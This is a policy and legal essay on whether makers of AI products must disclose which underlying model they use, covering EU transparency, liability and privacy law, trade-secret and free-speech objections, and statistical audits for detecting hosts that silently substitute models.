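Companies don't have to tell users which AI model a product uses. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), users must be told that they are dealing with something artificial and non-human. The Commission gives "this system uses LLMs" (large language models) as an example of a statement that is not enough by itself. "Powered by Marram 3 Small" would presumably fail for the same reason, since a child wouldn't know that Marram is an AI company.

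Fernleaf could comply by having the owl say "I'm a computer program, not a person" at the start of the first session. The Commission wants notices that children can understand, and thinks products for children are likely to need periodic reminders. The owl would also have to say that it is an AI if a pupil asked what it was. If a parent asked which company's model it was, Fernleaf could apparently comply by having the owl repeat that it is an AI.

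The Commission expects more from AI agents. An agent that books a restaurant table, for example, should disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. The restaurant would learn the customer's name, but not which company's model the agent uses.

Some products don't need a notice. The Commission's examples include coding assistants available only to professional developers, who can easily tell they are using an AI. Cursor might claim this exception, but it would have to show that amateurs can't get the product.

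National authorities will handle most enforcement of Article 50, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission's AI Office handles products whose maker also developed the model, such as ChatGPT.

General consumer law may require a little more. Sellers must describe a product's main characteristics before a customer buys it, and the Commission thinks AI functionality may be one of them, though it doesn't suggest that the model's name is. EU law also prohibits misleading claims about main characteristics. Alilo's product page says its talking bunny runs on GPT-4o mini. If it doesn't, the company could be breaking that rule. It could have avoided this risk by naming no model, so the law gives sellers a mild reason not to name one.

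### A parts list that buyers may never see

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", mainly hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM) in a common machine-readable format, according to the annexes on cyberresilienceact.eu. According to the online guide *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, they must give it to market surveillance authorities on request but don't have to publish it. They must tell users where to find the SBOM only if they decide to make it available (European Union, 2024). The Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, according to the encyclopedia entry *Cyber Resilience Act*.

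A regulator who obtained the SBOM for a talking bear might find the library that plays the bear's voice but not the model that writes its words. The duty covers components "contained in" the product, so Tansy, the imaginary toymaker, could argue, like the maker of an infusion pump in the US, that a model on Northpier's servers doesn't count.

Manufacturers must also tell ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. This helps when a criminal takes over a toy bear, but if the bear tells a child how to light matches, there may be no attacker and nothing to report.

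### How an injured family would find the model

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Its preamble also treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to *EU*, a legal news notice from DataGuidance.

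Suppose a family in Lyon buys one of Tansy's bears in January 2027. The bear tells their five-year-old how to light matches, and she burns her hand. The family can claim for the injury and any medically recognised psychological harm. If the bear had only upset her, they would probably have no claim under the directive.

The family can sue Tansy without knowing which model the bear uses. A manufacturer is liable for defective components it built into its product, including digital services the product needs to work properly. If Tansy is outside the EU, the family can sue the importer. If they can't identify any responsible company in the EU, they can ask the shop to name one or its own supplier. The shop becomes liable if it can't do so within a month. These rules would give the family the names of companies in the supply chain, but perhaps not the name of the model.

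The family would need the developer's name if they also wanted to sue Marram, perhaps because Tansy was nearly bankrupt. They could get it through the court:

1. The family sues Tansy and presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a hospital report and a recording of the bear.
2. They ask the court to order Tansy to disclose the model and snapshot it was using that day, the system prompt, the filter settings and any log of the conversation.
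3. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also restrict how the parties use trade secrets, so the parents may not be free to publish what they learn.
4. Tansy's records show that it rented Marram 3 Small through Northpier. The family adds Marram to the case and asks for its test results.

Marram can escape liability by proving that the fault lay in the bear's design, for example because Tansy set no limit on session length. Marram would need details of Tansy's safety configuration to prove this, and Tansy would have reason to look for faults in the model. In arguing their cases, the two companies could give the court a fuller account of the product than any declaration would.

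If Tansy refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the bear was defective unless Tansy proves otherwise. If the injury is typical of such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it. These presumptions put pressure on Tansy to disclose, but they also mean the family could win compensation without learning which model the bear used.

The order covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If Tansy never recorded which snapshot it was using, or deleted the conversation after 30 days, it would have nothing to hand over, and a court might not treat this as a refusal. The family could still ask the court to presume a defect, which it must do if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove and they show that a defect is likely. Even so, a company may be better off in court if it keeps poor records, which is a strong argument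 for requiring good ones.

Using an alias probably wouldn't protect Tansy. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability if the defect arose after the product went on sale, but not if the cause is a software update or related digital service within its control. Control includes updates it has authorised someone else to supply. By choosing an alias, Tansy arguably authorised whatever version Marram supplied next.

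Suing the developer of an open-weight model would be harder. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Moonshot could try to rely on this exemption if Tansy had downloaded Kimi K2.5 for free. The family could reply that Moonshot earns money from the model in other ways. Tansy would remain liable for the bear in either case.

Secrecy can also leave the developer open to a lawsuit for longer. The family has three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. If nobody could reasonably have known that Marram was involved, the three years for suing it might not have begun. The overall limit is ten years from the sale, or 25 for injuries that take a long time to appear.

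Other parents may eventually hear about the case. EU countries must publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, and the Commission must keep a public database of them. But a judgment could take years, and if Tansy settled early, there might be nothing to publish.

### When the privacy notice names only the host

The GDPR also requires Fernleaf to tell users who will receive their personal data, including any processor (a company that handles the data on Fernleaf's behalf). However, Article 13 lets it give "categories of recipients" instead of names. Fernleaf could therefore write "AI service providers", like the nine mental-health apps that mentioned only "AI services".

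A parent can learn more by filing an access request. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people who file such requests are generally entitled to the names of the recipients of their data. The Commission has since proposed amendments to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

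Apple has a stricter rule for apps in its store. It changed its data-sharing rules in November 2025 (Sifaoui, 2025, *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software*). Its *App Review Guidelines* now require an app to disclose clearly where it will share personal data, "including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first. Cult of Mac reported that this was the first time Apple had specifically mentioned AI companies in its store rules.

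Apple does reject apps under this rule. In *iOS App Review*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the maker of the Tenkobo app quotes a rejection notice about its use of Google's Gemini. Apple wanted the app to state what data it would send and to whom, and to ask permission before sending it. The notice did not require the app to name the model or its version. The developer said the app already met Apple's requirements and complained that Apple wouldn't explain what was missing.

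Suppose Fernleaf switches to Kimi K2.5, which Northpier runs on servers in the United States. Before the child asks the first question, a parent sees this message: "To explain homework answers, we send your child's questions and photos to Northpier, a company in the United States. Do you agree?"

The message would probably satisfy Apple's rule, and it names the recipient, as is preferred under the GDPR. It doesn't mention Moonshot and doesn't have to, because Moonshot never receives the child's data. A parent could easily conclude that Northpier, or at least an American company, had developed the model. Under the Trump administration's plan for website notices, she would learn that the model was Chinese but not necessarily that Northpier was running it.

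Whether she can identify the developer from such a message depends on how Fernleaf gets its model:

| Fernleaf's arrangement | AI company that receives the child's words | Does its name reveal the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Rents Marram's model from Marram | Marram | Yes |
| Rents Marram's model from Northpier | Northpier | No |
| Pays Northpier to run Kimi K2.5 | Northpier | No |
| Runs Kimi K2.5 on its own servers | None | No |
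| Stores a small open-weight model on the child's phone | None | No |

Storing the model on the phone is the best of these arrangements for privacy, but the parent sees no AI company's name. The GDPR exists to protect personal data, so this isn't a flaw in the law. The journaling app Rosebud, whose policy named Groq but not Google, may be a real example of a notice that names only the host.

### What a consumer can demand

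Neither these laws nor Apple's rule gives consumers a general right to know the model's name, version or safety configuration. A parent may learn the developer's name from a privacy notice if the developer also hosts the model. She could learn the version and filter settings through a lawsuit, but only after someone has been hurt, and a judge might restrict how she uses the information.

The EU could close part of this gap with little extra work for companies. Fernleaf already knows the name of the model it rents and already has to show pupils a notice that the owl is an AI. The EU could require that notice to link to a page giving the model's name, version and date of last change. A link would be better than a longer notice because the Commission worries that people stop reading banners when they see too many.

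## The trade-secret objection: cigarette ingredients and xAI's suit against California

A company can object that a public page naming its model and settings would reveal trade secrets. In the United States this objection is partly constitutional, because trade secrets count as property and the government has to pay for property it takes. A federal appeals court accepted the argument for cigarette ingredients in 2002. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now making it against a California law on training data.

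### Five possible secrets

Information is a trade secret if its owner has tried to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it, according to xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Under the federal definition, competitors must also be unable to discover it easily by proper means, which include taking a product apart to see how it works.

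Suppose Fernleaf, the homework app, has fine-tuned a model that it rents from Marram, the imaginary developer. Its claims might look like this:

| Item | Does Fernleaf keep it secret? | Is the secrecy worth money? | Can outsiders find it out? | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's name | Perhaps, if its supply contracts are confidential | A little | Often | Weak |
| Version | Perhaps | Very little, and not for long | Sometimes | Weak |
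| Fine-tuning recipe | Yes, if staff sign confidentiality agreements | A lot | Rarely | Strong |
| System prompt | Yes, though the model may repeat it to users | Some | Often, at least in part | Moderate |
| Filter thresholds | Yes | Little to rivals, more to attackers | Roughly, after many attempts | Doubtful |

The model's name has some commercial value. If Fernleaf tried 12 models on 5,000 worksheets before choosing Marram's, a rival who learned the name could skip much of that work. But the name is hard to keep secret once the product is on sale. A developer found Kimi's name in the traffic of Cursor's Composer 2, for example. A company whose privacy policy already names the model's developer has given up most of its claim to secrecy. Disclosing the version as well adds little, because a rival gains almost nothing from knowing that Fernleaf uses the September snapshot instead of the June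 one.

The fine-tuning recipe is different because an outsider can't work it out by chatting with the owl. It includes the choice of training examples, the proportions of each kind and the way Fernleaf scored the model's answers. xAI cites a ruling that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret, so the recipe might qualify even if every worksheet in it were freely available.

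A rival could paste Fernleaf's system prompt into its own app, so a long prompt that staff have corrected for two years is worth protecting, though a short one like "You are a patient owl" probably isn't. Users can sometimes get a model to output its prompt, which weakens any claim that the text is secret.

Trade-secret law is an awkward fit for the filter thresholds, because it protects a commercial advantage and a threshold of 0.80 is of little use to a competitor with a different filter and different users. Fernleaf would do better to rely on the security argument for hiding the threshold.

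### Other reasons for silence

Companies also have commercial reasons for not naming the model that have little to do with copying. Suppose Fernleaf charges a school district $8 per pupil per month, and each pupil asks 200 questions a month, each using 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens. If Marram's public prices are $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, the model costs Fernleaf 40 cents per pupil per month. A district that knew the model could calculate this and ask for a discount. Fernleaf would rather avoid that negotiation, even though it could fairly reply that it also pays for staff and testing.

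Fernleaf may also lose bargaining power with Marram. If districts have approved the app as a product built on Marram 3 Small, Fernleaf can't quietly switch to another developer's model when Marram raises its prices.

Disclosure could also make a product look like a thin layer over another company's model, which may be why Cursor didn't mention Kimi at launch. An investor might pay less for a company that rents or adapts its main technology than for one that develops it. That is a strong motive for silence, but a fact isn't a trade secret just because it would embarrass the company. The argument about prices is better, because courts can treat a company's costs as a trade secret. However, a declaration would reveal only which public price list to look at, and Fernleaf could keep any discount secret.

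### Philip Morris v. Reilly

In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law requiring tobacco companies to report each brand's added ingredients in order of amount. The state could publish this information if it had a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that doing so "could reduce risks to public health" and its attorney general advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking of property. Philip Morris and other companies sued before handing over any lists.

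The companies had spent millions of dollars on their recipes, and some of the brands were worth billions. They had also tried to copy one another, but laboratory tests showed them only the chemical composition of a rival's cigarette, not how to make it. They argued that a ranked list of ingredients would make copying much easier, and Massachusetts did not dispute this.

In December 2002 the Court of Appeals for the First Circuit ruled for the companies, by two votes to one, in *Philip Morris Incorporated v. Reilly*. In the lead opinion, Judge Torruella (2002) weighed three factors courts often use to decide whether a regulation takes property: whether the owner could reasonably expect to keep it, how much the owner would lose, and the character of the government's action. He thought the first two favoured the companies but might not be enough. He decided the case on the third, because the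 state could completely destroy a valuable secret for only a possible benefit.

Torruella also saw less damaging ways to protect smokers. Texas collected full ingredient lists for each brand but kept trade secrets confidential. Minnesota made companies report only certain harmful substances, such as arsenic and formaldehyde, and published the results. The tobacco companies complied with both laws without complaint. He added that a full list might be worse for public health, since smokers could overlook a dangerous ingredient among dozens of harmless ones.

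### How the judges read Monsanto

Massachusetts relied on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about safety data that pesticide manufacturers had given to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. Whether publishing them would be a taking depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

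- **Before 1972**, the law made no promise of secrecy, so publication would not be a taking.
- **From 1972 to 1978**, it guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential. Publishing them could be a taking, and the government would then owe compensation.
- **After 1978**, companies knew that the EPA might publish health and safety data. Monsanto submitted its data anyway in return for permission to sell its pesticides, so it could not complain.

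Massachusetts argued that tobacco companies, like Monsanto after 1978, would know the conditions and could choose whether to sell in the state. Torruella disagreed because Monsanto had received a valuable government benefit, a registration, whereas the tobacco companies would get only the right to sell a legal product. He thought a state could not make them give up their property in return for that right.

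By the same reasoning, the government could ask more of Calder, the imaginary maker of a medical app, than of Fernleaf. Unlike Fernleaf, Calder needs the FDA's permission to sell its app, and that permission is much like a pesticide registration.

Judge Selya agreed with the result but thought Torruella had made the case too complicated. He read *Monsanto* to mean that publishing a secret was a taking whenever its owner could reasonably expect it to stay secret, however useful publication might be. Torruella replied that this reading would cast doubt on many laws that allow disclosure to protect health.

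Judge Lipez dissented. He agreed that publishing a complete list would almost certainly be a taking, but the law also allowed Massachusetts to publish only the harmful ingredients. The state had to give 60 days' notice, and a company could block publication by going to court. Lipez would have waited to see what the state tried to publish.

The ruling therefore supports secrecy less than the result suggests. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons, and two of the three judges looked favourably on narrower disclosure. Torruella also noted that a company normally has to seek compensation for a taking, not an order to stop it, but Massachusetts had not raised the point.

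### A supplier's name and a recipe

The tobacco companies were protecting a list that would help a rival make the same cigarette. The name "Marram 3 Small" would not let a rival make Fernleaf's app, because the rival would still lack the training examples, the prompt and the filters. Disclosing the name is closer to disclosing that "brand X contains ingredient Y", which Lipez was willing to let the state publish.

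The comparison supports disclosure less strongly if Fernleaf has added almost nothing to the model, because a rival could then learn most of what it needs from the model's name. But in that case most of the value belongs to Marram, which sells the model openly, and Fernleaf has little of its own for the law to protect.

Torruella also discussed *Corn Products v. Eddy*, a 1919 case in which the Supreme Court said that a manufacturer has no constitutional right to sell goods without giving buyers "fair information" about them. The product was a syrup whose formula was already on the label, so the case did not really test secrecy. Torruella thought "fair information" could be less than a full list of ingredients. He pointed out that US food law lets manufacturers write "spices" or "flavoring" without naming each one. A declaration could likewise give the model's name and version and state that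 the app filters both the child's words and the owl's, without giving the thresholds.

### xAI's case against California

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data includes personal information, and whether the developer cleaned it. The law also covers companies that substantially modify an AI system, so Fernleaf might have to post a summary of its marked homework. The 12 topics don't include the name of a base model, so Cursor could apparently have complied without mentioning Kimi.

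xAI sued three days before the law took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". In its January motion, xAI claimed as secrets the sources of its data, the size of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them. It argued that rivals would use a summary to find and fill gaps in their own data. It also cited *Philip Morris* and said it had begun investing in 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill.

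xAI had posted a short disclosure of its own as a precaution, which it said revealed no trade secrets. Its worry was that California would demand more. The law doesn't define a "dataset", and xAI complained that it could not tell whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports California's reply that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. This is a good answer as long as the state accepts summaries like the one OpenAI posted, which grouped the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material and information from users. Rivals and consumers would both learn very little from that summary.

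The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, had recently decided a similar dispute, *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025). Oregon requires drug companies to report pricing information. The state normally keeps trade secrets confidential but may publish them if the public interest requires it. The industry group PhRMA argued that every such publication would be a taking. According to FindLaw, the court rejected that argument. Oregon had not yet published any trade secrets, according to the law blog Inverse Condemnation. PhRMA (2026) has petitioned the Supreme Court to review the decision.

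xAI points out that Oregon considers each case separately, whereas AB 2013 has no procedure for marking anything as confidential. This is one of its better arguments. A declaration law could avoid the problem by listing a few facts that are always public and letting companies ask for confidentiality for the rest.

### The test for compelled facts

xAI also argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The result may depend on which of three tests the courts apply.

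The easiest test for the government to meet comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court held that a state can require a business to add "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

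*Central Hudson* (1980) sets a harder test for regulating commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial government interest and must not be more extensive than necessary. The hardest test, strict scrutiny, requires a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it, and few laws survive it.

xAI wants strict scrutiny. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal instead applied *Central Hudson* and refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes much of his order. Bernal was inclined to think that the summaries would pass the *Zauderer* test, but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used it outside cases about misleading advertising. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of the information. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI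 Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

California's win was limited. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually succeed on its speech claim, and said evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force, Bernal has paused his own proceedings, and the appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now.

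In a brief filed in the appeal, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compares the summaries to an ingredient label and asks the court to apply *Zauderer*. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University that might have sided with xAI, also supports a relaxed test (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

A duty to name a model should be easier to defend than AB 2013. "This app uses Marram 3 Small" is a short statement of fact, and nobody has to interpret the word "dataset" to write it. xAI itself argues that consumers care how a model performs, and that test reports are more useful to them than lists of training data. This supports naming the model, since a parent can't look up a test report without knowing which model the app uses.

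Other disclosure duties would be legally riskier. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report on their content-moderation policies, partly because it required them to express views on contested topics. A duty to say whether a model is "safe for children" could fail for the same reason. The Trump administration's proposed notices about Chinese models would state a fact, but a company could argue that a notice meant to "name and shame" is controversial. Legislators should also give a better reason than consumers' curiosity. Bernal noted that curiosity alone is generally not enough, whereas tracing a dangerous fault to every affected product is a more substantial interest.

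### "AI model facts"

Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, has proposed a shorter disclosure. *AI Model Facts*, by the firm's Matt Perault, suggests a fact sheet listing a model's release date, the date its training data ends, the languages it supports, the location of its developer's headquarters, links to its terms of service, and its scores on standard tests.

Perault argues that longer disclosures mainly hurt start-ups. A mistake can bring penalties, so a company has to check every statement, and a start-up may have no lawyer on staff. He also warns that requiring companies to predict risks or discuss bias would probably be unconstitutional.

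The fact sheet would be cheap to produce and useful to someone choosing between models. But it wouldn't tell a parent which model Fernleaf uses, because only developers of base models would have to publish one. Perault would exempt start-ups that fine-tune an open-source model because they may not know how the original developer trained it. That is a fair reason not to ask Cursor about Moonshot's training data, but Cursor knew that its base model was Kimi K2.5. Perault accepts that governments could require these companies to disclose facts they know, so his principle would allow a duty to name the base model.

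Andreessen Horowitz makes money when start-ups succeed, and has invested in both xAI and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Perault doesn't mention these investments. The firm's interest is a reason to look closely at who the proposal exempts, though he may still be right about the cost of compliance.

### Narrower duties

Fernleaf could declare everything to a regulator only, as tobacco companies did in Texas and suppliers do in the FDA's master files. Rivals would learn nothing unless the file leaked, and investors would not see that the app was a thin layer over Marram's model. A written promise of confidentiality would also protect Fernleaf, because under *Monsanto* the government might owe compensation if it broke the promise. The cost of keeping records would remain, as would some of the free-speech objection, since Perault cites a Ninth Circuit ruling that the First Amendment also limits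 what companies can be required to report only to the government. However, that case involved companies' opinions about risks to children, so it is a weaker argument against requiring them to report a model's name. Parents and schools would still not know which model they were buying.

**The law could delay publication.** Fernleaf might have to name each model six months after it started using it. Pesticide law similarly gave manufacturers a period of exclusive use for new ingredients. By the time a rival learned the results of Fernleaf's testing, there would probably be better models to rent. The delay answers most of the worry about rivals copying the choice of model, but not the worry about them copying a prompt or recipe that Fernleaf is still using. A company that wants to look more original than it is would object just as much to a delayed notice. Six months is also a long time for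 buyers to wait. Cursor replaced Composer 2 after about two months, so its customers would have learned about Kimi only after the next model came out.

**A regulator could publish details after an incident.** US law already lets the EPA release confidential information about chemicals when this is necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk. This condition is much stricter than the "could reduce risks" standard in Massachusetts. If a talking bear told a child how to light matches, the regulator could name its model and version and say whether it had a time limit. By then, few rivals would want to copy the product. Its maker could still argue about whether the failure was serious enough, and the maker would have had to pay for good records beforehand. The regulator should keep filter thresholds confidential if other products use the same ones.

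**Contracts could forbid secrecy about safety.** A school district could refuse to buy Fernleaf unless the company agreed that the model's name, safety test results and past incidents were not confidential. Fernleaf has no right to disclose Marram's secrets, so it would need a matching term in its contract with Marram. Claims about takings and compelled speech would be much weaker because Fernleaf would have agreed to the terms, but they might not disappear, since a public school district is still part of the government. The burden on small companies could grow if every district wrote its own terms.

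Legislators could void any contract term that stops a product maker from telling customers or regulators about a safety problem. Congress did something similar in 2016 for terms that stop customers from posting honest reviews. Such a rule would not require anyone to publish anything, so it would raise no compelled-speech problem. However, it would help only companies that want to speak, and a parent who pays $8 a month for an app is in no position to negotiate for disclosure.

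## Checking whether the declared model is the one that runs

All of these duties depend on accurate declarations. Fernleaf could list "Marram 3 Small" on its website in good faith and still be wrong, because it sees only the text that its host, Northpier, sends back.

Northpier has a reason to cheat, because it can charge Fernleaf for Marram 3 Small and save money by running a smaller model or a compressed (quantized) copy that needs less memory. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, add that a host may switch models innocently when too many requests arrive at once.

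A declaration can also become outdated when nobody cheats. According to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), DeepSeek planned to answer every request for V4 Pro with the smaller V4.1 Flash from 14 September. A product maker that had declared V4 Pro would have had to correct its page that day, even though it hadn't changed its code.

Routers cause a similar problem. The news site yam News reported in July 2026 that when Anthropic's filters flag a sensitive request to its Fable 5 model, the less capable Opus 4.8 may answer instead. Anthropic notifies the user, and the response includes the name of the model that wrote it. But a product label reading "Fable 5" would still be wrong for some of the most sensitive conversations.

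### A test with 20 questions

Suppose an auditor asks a model to choose between A and B. Marram 3 Small picks A 90% of the time, and the cheaper model that Northpier might use instead picks A 60% of the time. The auditor asks 20 times and raises an alarm if A comes up 15 times or fewer.

The real model would give 18 A's on average and the substitute 12. The number of A's follows a binomial distribution, so the auditor can calculate how often each threshold would lead to a mistake:

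| Alarm at | Honest host wrongly flagged | Substitute caught |
|---|---|---|
| 14 A's or fewer | 1% | 87% |
| 15 A's or fewer | 4% | 95% |
| 16 A's or fewer | 13% | 98% |

The test gets much weaker if Northpier substitutes only some of the time. If it uses the cheaper model for half of all requests, A comes up 75% of the time and the auditor catches the substitution in 59% of tests. If it uses the cheaper model for a tenth of requests, A comes up 87% of the time and the auditor catches the substitution in 11% of tests. To catch substitution at that lower rate 95% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the auditor would need about 1,200 questions.

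Even a 4% false-alarm rate matters when most companies are honest. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 apps, 20 of which have false declarations. It would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag about 42 honest apps. If it repeated the test on every flagged app, about 18 false declarations and 2 honest apps would remain. Repeating the test removes most false alarms caused by chance, but it doesn't help an honest app whose system prompt makes the model prefer B, because that app would fail every time.

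### Comparing whole answers

Most answers are longer than one letter, and a model rarely answers the same question identically twice. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) adapts a standard statistical method, the two-sample test, to this problem. An auditor sends the same prompts to the product and to a reference copy of the declared model, then tests whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. The auditor can download the reference copy if the model is open-weight, but has to rent access from the developer if it is closed.

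The test measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts with a function *k* that scores how similar two answers are. The auditor takes the average similarity between pairs of reference answers, adds the average similarity between pairs of product answers, and subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference answer and a product answer. In symbols:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

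Here P is the reference copy's distribution of answers and Q is the product's. The answers x and x′ are drawn independently from P, and y and y′ from Q. E means the average. If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

For the A-or-B question, let *k* be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two answers from Marram's model match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two from the substitute match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If one answer comes from each model, they match with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. So MMD² = 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

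For longer text, Gao and colleagues count the positions where two answers have the same token. This measure is crude, since one extra word at the start shifts everything after it, but it worked better than the alternatives they tried. In their main experiment, they used 25 unfinished Wikipedia passages as prompts and collected about ten answers to each.

A small sample will fairly often give an MMD above zero even if the models are identical, so the auditor needs to know how large a value chance could produce. To estimate this, the auditor can pool both sources' answers to each prompt, split them randomly into two groups and recalculate the MMD, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

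With ten answers per prompt, the test detected compressed copies and copies with a hidden watermark in their text at a median rate of 77.4%. It did better when the researchers swapped in a completely different model. Among 13 models, it detected every swap except those between some members of Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where customers can send requests to a model) run by nine companies. All 31 supposedly served one of four Llama models, but 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

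This doesn't mean that 11 hosts were cheating. A compressed copy, a software bug or a different setting could each explain a failure, and only two of the companies had disclosed changes that would affect the answers. But some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says the company did not see the results before publication.)

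### Resellers and silent updates

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers, which sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer them. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, and tested eight models from each of three popular services in depth.

The main tool was LLMmap, which identifies a model by sending eight prepared questions through an application and comparing the answers with those of known models (*Say Shibboleth*, 2026). An auditor can use it without knowing which model to expect. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 appeared to be running a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually far from the official version's.

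The researchers also tried the method on six endpoints they set up themselves. LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints running the declared model 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. The two-sample test had a similar false-alarm rate, 4.67%, but missed 18.67% of substitutes. At a 3% false-alarm rate, we would expect fewer than one mistaken failure among 24 endpoints, so most of the 11 failures are probably real.

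The identities of the substitutes are less certain. The "GPT-5" sold by two resellers had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official model on a hard mathematics test, which seems far too good for a model that small. LLMmap can only match a model to one on its list, so the resellers may have been using one that wasn't on it.

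A correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee a good product either. All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for the official version. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers had limited how long the model could reason before answering. If so, the resellers declared the model truthfully, but buyers would also have needed to know the settings.

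These figures are weak evidence about authorised hosts such as Amazon. They are more relevant to a company like Alilo, which makes the talking bunny and may not know which model a reseller is giving it.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced updates. They sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints run by 10 companies every hour for more than four months, and recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to the most likely first tokens of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, but a lasting jump suggests that something has changed.

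They found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable because the developer's files are public. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included the dated snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". When the researchers asked four of the companies about earlier changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details, although one of them, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

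The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software. It also needs the probabilities, and Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the broker OpenRouter provided them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a version that needs only text. It looks for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two answers, because even a small change to the model can change which answer it gives.

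### Later tests

Asking the owl which model it is would be an unreliable test for a parent. Cai and colleagues gave three models a one-line system prompt telling them they were Llama, and the models then identified themselves correctly much less often. Even without that prompt, they usually gave only a family name such as "Gemma", not the size or whether the copy was compressed.

Cai and colleagues also found that the two-sample test was no better than chance when a host used answers from a compressed version of the model for 20% of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, adds that honest hosts choose different settings for randomness and repetition, and some add their own system prompts, usually without telling customers. After the researchers adjusted the two-sample test to allow for these differences, the test, given 200 requests, caught none of the hosts that substituted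 10% of answers.

The new method in *API-TAIL* does better. It calculates how unlikely each answer would be if the declared model had written it, corrects for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that still look too unlikely. Under the same conditions, it caught the main substitutes in 33% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. However, it never detected one older version of the declared model under ordinary settings. It also requires a copy of the declared model's parameters, so it works only for open-weight models.

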